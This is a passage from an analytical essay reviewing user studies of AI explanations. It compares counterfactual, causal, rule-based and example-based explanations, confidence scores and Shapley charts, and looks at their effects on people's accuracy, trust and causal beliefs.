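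| Trust in the app | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The satisfaction and trust figures are totals of eight ratings from 1 to 5. In accuracy, only the counterfactual and control groups differed significantly, by fewer than four correct answers out of 80, and the causal group fell between them. The paper reports an effect size of d = 0.22 for the difference between the counterfactual and control groups, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the averages and standard deviations it reports imply a figure closer to 0.6.

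The ratings differed more, with counterfactual explanations scoring 0.76 standard deviations higher than causal ones for satisfaction and 0.88 higher for trust. However, they did not score significantly higher than the control group's bare statements on either measure, so people may have disliked the causal sentences as much as they liked the counterfactual ones, perhaps because the causal sentences added so little. Participants could already see in a table that John had drunk 4 units, so they learned from the causal sentence only which feature to look at. The counterfactual sentence added a new number, 3, which helped to show where the limit lay.

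Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, left that number out. One causal explanation, for example, was that Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units, and the counterfactual version was that she would have been over it if she had drunk more. Half the participants used SafeLimit and half used ChemSafe, an app that supposedly judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. ChemSafe's cases were the same but had unfamiliar names, so units of alcohol became pH and a full or empty stomach became a "PNEC rating".

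Participants rated how helpful each of 16 explanations was and then responded to 16 new cases. In two of the four experiments, they predicted the app's decision. In the other two, they imagined the details were their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical.

| Experiment | App's decisions | Task | People | Explanations rated more helpful | Explanations that led to more accurate answers |
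|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Predict the app | 177 | Counterfactual | No significant difference |
| 2 | Right | Decide for oneself | 173 | No significant difference (p = 0.068, favouring counterfactual) | Counterfactual |
| 3a | Wrong | Predict the app | 184 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 3b | Wrong | Decide for oneself | 186 | No significant difference (p = 0.06) | No significant difference |

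In the first experiment, the type of explanation accounted for about 11% of the variation in helpfulness ratings after controlling for familiarity, but it made no detectable difference to accuracy. Familiarity had a larger effect on accuracy. Participants correctly predicted the outputs of SafeLimit, the more familiar system, 66% of the time and those of ChemSafe 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

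In the second experiment, counterfactual explanations had a small advantage over causal ones for people's own decisions, accounting for about 3% of the variation. Participants who had read counterfactual explanations did better on eight of the 16 cases, and those who had read causal ones did better on six. Counterfactual explanations helped more when the right answer was "under the limit" or "safe", and causal ones helped more when it was "over the limit" or "unsafe". Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more force when it mentions the bad outcome, as in "she would have been over the limit if" and "he was over the limit because".

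If this pattern also held for loans, it would be a reason against the usual practice of giving counterfactuals to rejected applicants. A causal explanation such as "The model refused because your income was $30,000" mentions the bad outcome, while a counterfactual such as "the model would have approved with an income of $60,000" does not. One analysis of 16 cases about alcohol and chemicals is weak evidence for changing the practice, but it does show that counterfactual explanations can be better on average and still be worse in the cases that matter most.

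### Picturing two possibilities

Celar and Byrne had expected counterfactuals to help because of a theory about how people mentally represent sentences. According to this theory, when people hear "she was under the limit because she drank on a full stomach", they at first picture only the possibility in which she drank on a full stomach and was under the limit, though they can think of alternatives later. When they hear "she would have been over the limit if she had drunk on an empty stomach", they start by picturing both the imagined possibility, in which her stomach was empty and she was over the limit, and the actual one.

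Some of the evidence comes from eye-tracking experiments, in which people who hear a counterfactual look at pictures of both the facts and the alternative, while people who hear a causal statement look only at the picture of the facts. The theory also implies that counterfactuals take more mental effort, because people must keep two possibilities in mind instead of one. This may be why people asked to reflect on an imagined misfortune produce about twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts, a finding that Warren and colleagues cite.

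The theory explains quite well why people call counterfactual explanations more helpful, but it explains people's accuracy less well. If a counterfactual supplies more information, it should also help people predict an app's decisions, and in the first experiment it did not. Celar and Byrne reply that people mostly use counterfactual thoughts to plan their own actions, so the extra information helps when they decide for themselves. That fits the overall result of the second experiment but not the reversal for bad outcomes, since people should picture two possibilities whether the outcome is good or bad. The suggestion about mentioning the bad outcome would explain the reversal, but it is a separate idea that the researchers added after seeing the results.

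A later experiment suggests that the form of a counterfactual also matters. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared no explanation, feature importance scores, counterfactuals that give a single value, and counterfactuals that give an interval. For each case, participants estimated the true answer and the AI's prediction, then saw both along with any explanation. Only the interval counterfactuals significantly improved both understanding and the trust people showed in the system. The result gives some support to counterfactuals in general, but less to the single-value kind that Warren and colleagues tested.

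*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which examines whether AI models can stand in for human participants, compares their results with a fixed human ranking of "counterfactual > causal > control". The averages in Warren and colleagues' study followed this order, but neither they nor Celar and Byrne found a significant difference between counterfactual and causal explanations when people predicted a system's behaviour. A model that also showed no difference between the two would fail to match the fixed ranking, even though it agreed with both experiments.

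### When the system is wrong

For the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and explanation. A SafeLimit explanation might now be that someone was under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach. SafeLimit users noticed that something was wrong and rated its explanations much lower than ChemSafe users rated ChemSafe's. ChemSafe users had no knowledge of their own that would help them spot the errors.

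The SafeLimit group's predictions matched the app's wrong decisions only 42% of the time, against 52% for the ChemSafe group. Even after seeing 16 wrong decisions in a row, the SafeLimit group kept predicting what a sensible app would do. When they decided for themselves, they agreed with the app 43% of the time, so 57% of their decisions were correct by the real formula. Knowing something about alcohol protected people from following the app's errors, and neither type of explanation protected them better than the other.

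Mistakes are harder to notice when a system is usually right than when it is always wrong. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested a more realistic error rate with an invented system that advised people with diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual and was right two-thirds of the time. The 45 participants, who did not have diabetes, first learned from feedback that the system made mistakes and then decided on the dose in 30 new situations. Those who saw an explanation with the advice followed it more often than those who saw the advice alone, including when it was wrong, and their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

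Rule-based explanations stated, for example, that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Example-based explanations described two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had proved right and one in which different advice had. There is strong evidence that examples made people follow the advice more often (p < 0.001). The evidence for rules is weak (p = 0.049) and comes from an analysis that excluded one participant who had followed the advice only a third of the time.

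A far larger study, published by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, had a similar result. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that the study had more than 1,500 participants, and that those who saw explanations were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations even when these were incorrect. Readers can therefore treat a causal or contrastive explanation as an epistemic one, taking an account of how the system arrived at its advice as a reason to believe the advice.

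### What people learn from a contrast

Van der Waa and colleagues call both of their explanation types contrastive, because each compares the system's advice with advice it did not give. The rules are also counterfactual, and the examples resemble Miller's question "Why P here but Q there?". They tested what people learned from each type in a separate experiment with 45 other participants. Participants worked through 18 situations with the system's advice. They then saw 30 new situations without explanations, and for each one they predicted the advice and picked the feature that decided it.

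Rules made people significantly better at picking the decisive feature, but examples made no significant difference. The group without explanations picked it correctly nearly 70% of the time. Neither type of explanation made people better at predicting the advice itself. Several participants said afterwards that the explanations were hard to apply to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held.

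The loan example can explain the gap between these two results. An applicant who learns that time in the job separates "refuse" from "refer" knows which feature to look at, but cannot predict the output for someone with a different income and debt, because a single contrast does not show how the features combine.

The experiment does not show whether contrast itself helps, because every explanation in it was contrastive. It compared two ways of presenting a contrast, or compared a contrastive explanation with no explanation. To isolate the effect of contrast, researchers would have to compare answers to "Why this advice?" with answers to "Why this advice rather than that?" for the same cases.

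### What people do with confidence

Le and colleagues asked participants to predict a model's confidence. A manager who already has that figure must instead decide when to follow the model and when to overrule it. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, studied this decision with 72 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The workers guessed whether people in census records from 1994 earned more than $50,000, then chose whether to keep their own answer or switch to the model's. They gained 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. Half of them saw the model's confidence, stated as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's record.

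Confidence scores affected trust as intended. Workers who saw them switched to the model's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while workers who didn't see them switched about equally often at every confidence level. This held even when the model's answer was hidden and workers had to decide whether to let it answer for them.

Yet the scores did not make the final answers more accurate. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75% of the time, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. The workers were also unsure in cases where the model's confidence was low, so falling back on their own judgement did not help, and they usually already agreed with its high-confidence predictions. Zhang and colleagues also told half the workers that they had a fact the model was not given, the person's marital status, but this made no significant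 difference to how often they switched.

A confidence score is therefore most useful to someone who has information that the model lacks, as a loan officer who can see an applicant's savings may. It is probably less useful to a manager who has only the same three figures as the model.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of Shapley values, which showed how far each feature had pushed the prediction up or down. Participants apparently did not infer the model's uncertainty from the chart, even though the bars in each direction nearly balance when the model is unsure. They switched about equally often at every level of confidence, as did people without any explanation, and their final answers were, if anything, slightly worse. Only nine people saw the charts, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit. But another group of nine was enough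 to reveal the effect of confidence scores, so the charts are at best a much weaker guide to when the model is likely to be wrong.

*Investigating intelligibility for uncertain context-aware applications* (Lim and Dey, 2011) suggests that explanations can make people think less of a system by revealing its uncertainty. Lim and Dey varied the certainty of two applications, one that sensed location and one that sensed sound, and compared people's impressions of them with and without explanations. Explanations improved impressions of an application that was highly certain, but harmed them when it behaved appropriately but displayed low certainty.

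The study measured users' impressions, and a worse impression may be accurate, so this result is not in itself a reason to hide low certainty. If an application that is 55% certain happens to act correctly, a user who then trusts it less has not made a mistake, because nearly half of its actions at that level will be wrong if the figure is well calibrated. The same information can also help users decide when to rely on a model, as it did for the workers in Zhang and colleagues' study, who relied on the model more only in the cases that warranted it.

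### Mistaking the model for the world

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether readers mistake a counterfactual about a model for a causal claim about the world. Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group considered nine factors that might be related to salary, with no mention of AI. Another group learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example, that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

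Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how well each factor predicts salary and how strongly they would recommend that Tom act on it. The 32 people who read counterfactuals gave significantly stronger recommendations than either other group. Their ratings of how well the factors predict salary were no higher than those of the group that saw only the AI's prediction. The counterfactuals thus seem to have changed what people thought would happen if Tom acted, not just how accurate they thought the AI was.

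The effect was small and accounted for about 3% of the variation in recommendations (η² = 0.03). It appeared for most of the factors, including those more plausibly results of a high salary than causes of it, such as expensive clothes. It did not appear for an advanced degree or the choice between public and private employment, which people already considered good ways to earn more.

Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and found the effect again. This time, half of each group also read a note. For those who saw counterfactuals, the note said that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described those correlations, not what actually causes higher salaries. It lowered their recommendations to about the level of people who had seen only the prediction. A lender could easily add such a sentence, but a single line at the bottom of a letter might have less effect,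 since the participants saw the note again before each set of questions.

No group read causal explanations, so the study does not show that counterfactuals mislead people more than "because" sentences would. Some participants may also have assumed that the researchers would mention an office plant only if it mattered. That would still be a misreading, and applicants could make the same assumption about a lender's letter.

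Readers can draw unwarranted advice from attributions too. In the interviews behind *Explanation Navigator* (2026), several participants used the sign and size of a feature's contribution to judge which way to change the feature. This fails in the loan model, where the refused applicant's income and debt both count towards refusal when compared with an applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $10,000. The two contributions have the same sign, but the income would have to rise and the debt would have to fall. Participants also assumed that a pattern they saw for one applicant held for others. *Explanation Navigator* traces both errors to people making plausible guesses about how an explanation worked when it did not contain what they wanted to know.

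### Satisfaction measured in place of understanding

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than testing what they have learned from it. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for instance, had 167 people rate counterfactuals on qualities such as satisfaction and perceived accuracy. Such ratings are a fair measure of opinion but a poor substitute for a test of understanding. In van der Waa and colleagues' study, people who read rules felt that they understood the system better than people without explanations did, but they could not predict it significantly better. Across all participants, the correlation between how well they thought they understood the system and how well they predicted it was practically zero (−0.007).

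Warren and colleagues worry that explanations that please people without informing them could lead them to trust a system for no good reason, much as longer explanations from language models can.

People's satisfaction with a counterfactual also depends little on the model. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. The best predictors of overall satisfaction were whether raters thought the suggested change was feasible and whether they believed it would bring about the desired result. People were apparently judging the counterfactuals as advice. By that standard, "the model would have approved a younger applicant" is a bad explanation because nobody can become younger, even though it may be the most important thing for an applicant who suspects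 discrimination to know.

### How far the results reach

Most participants were crowd workers who had nothing at stake beyond a small payment and spent eight to thirty minutes on the task. Celar and Byrne excluded a third of the participants from their second experiment, the only one in which counterfactual explanations led to more accurate answers than causal ones. Of the 85 people excluded, 49 held strong views about drinking and driving or handling chemicals, and such people might well ignore any explanation from an app.

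The systems were simple. SafeLimit applies one formula to five features, the insulin adviser followed a short list of rules, and Tom's salary predictor was fictional. Researchers wrote the explanations themselves or derived them from the known formula, usually with one feature in each, so participants never saw a subtly unfaithful explanation. Celar and Byrne also chose cases close to the legal limit, where the right answer is hard to guess. This partly explains why accuracy stayed near 50%, and explanations might help more, or be less necessary, in clearer cases.

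Each of these simulated systems also had only two possible outputs. When someone asks why an app displayed "over the limit", the only possible foil is "under the limit", so the experiments could not test what happens when an explanation uses a different foil from the one the person has in mind.
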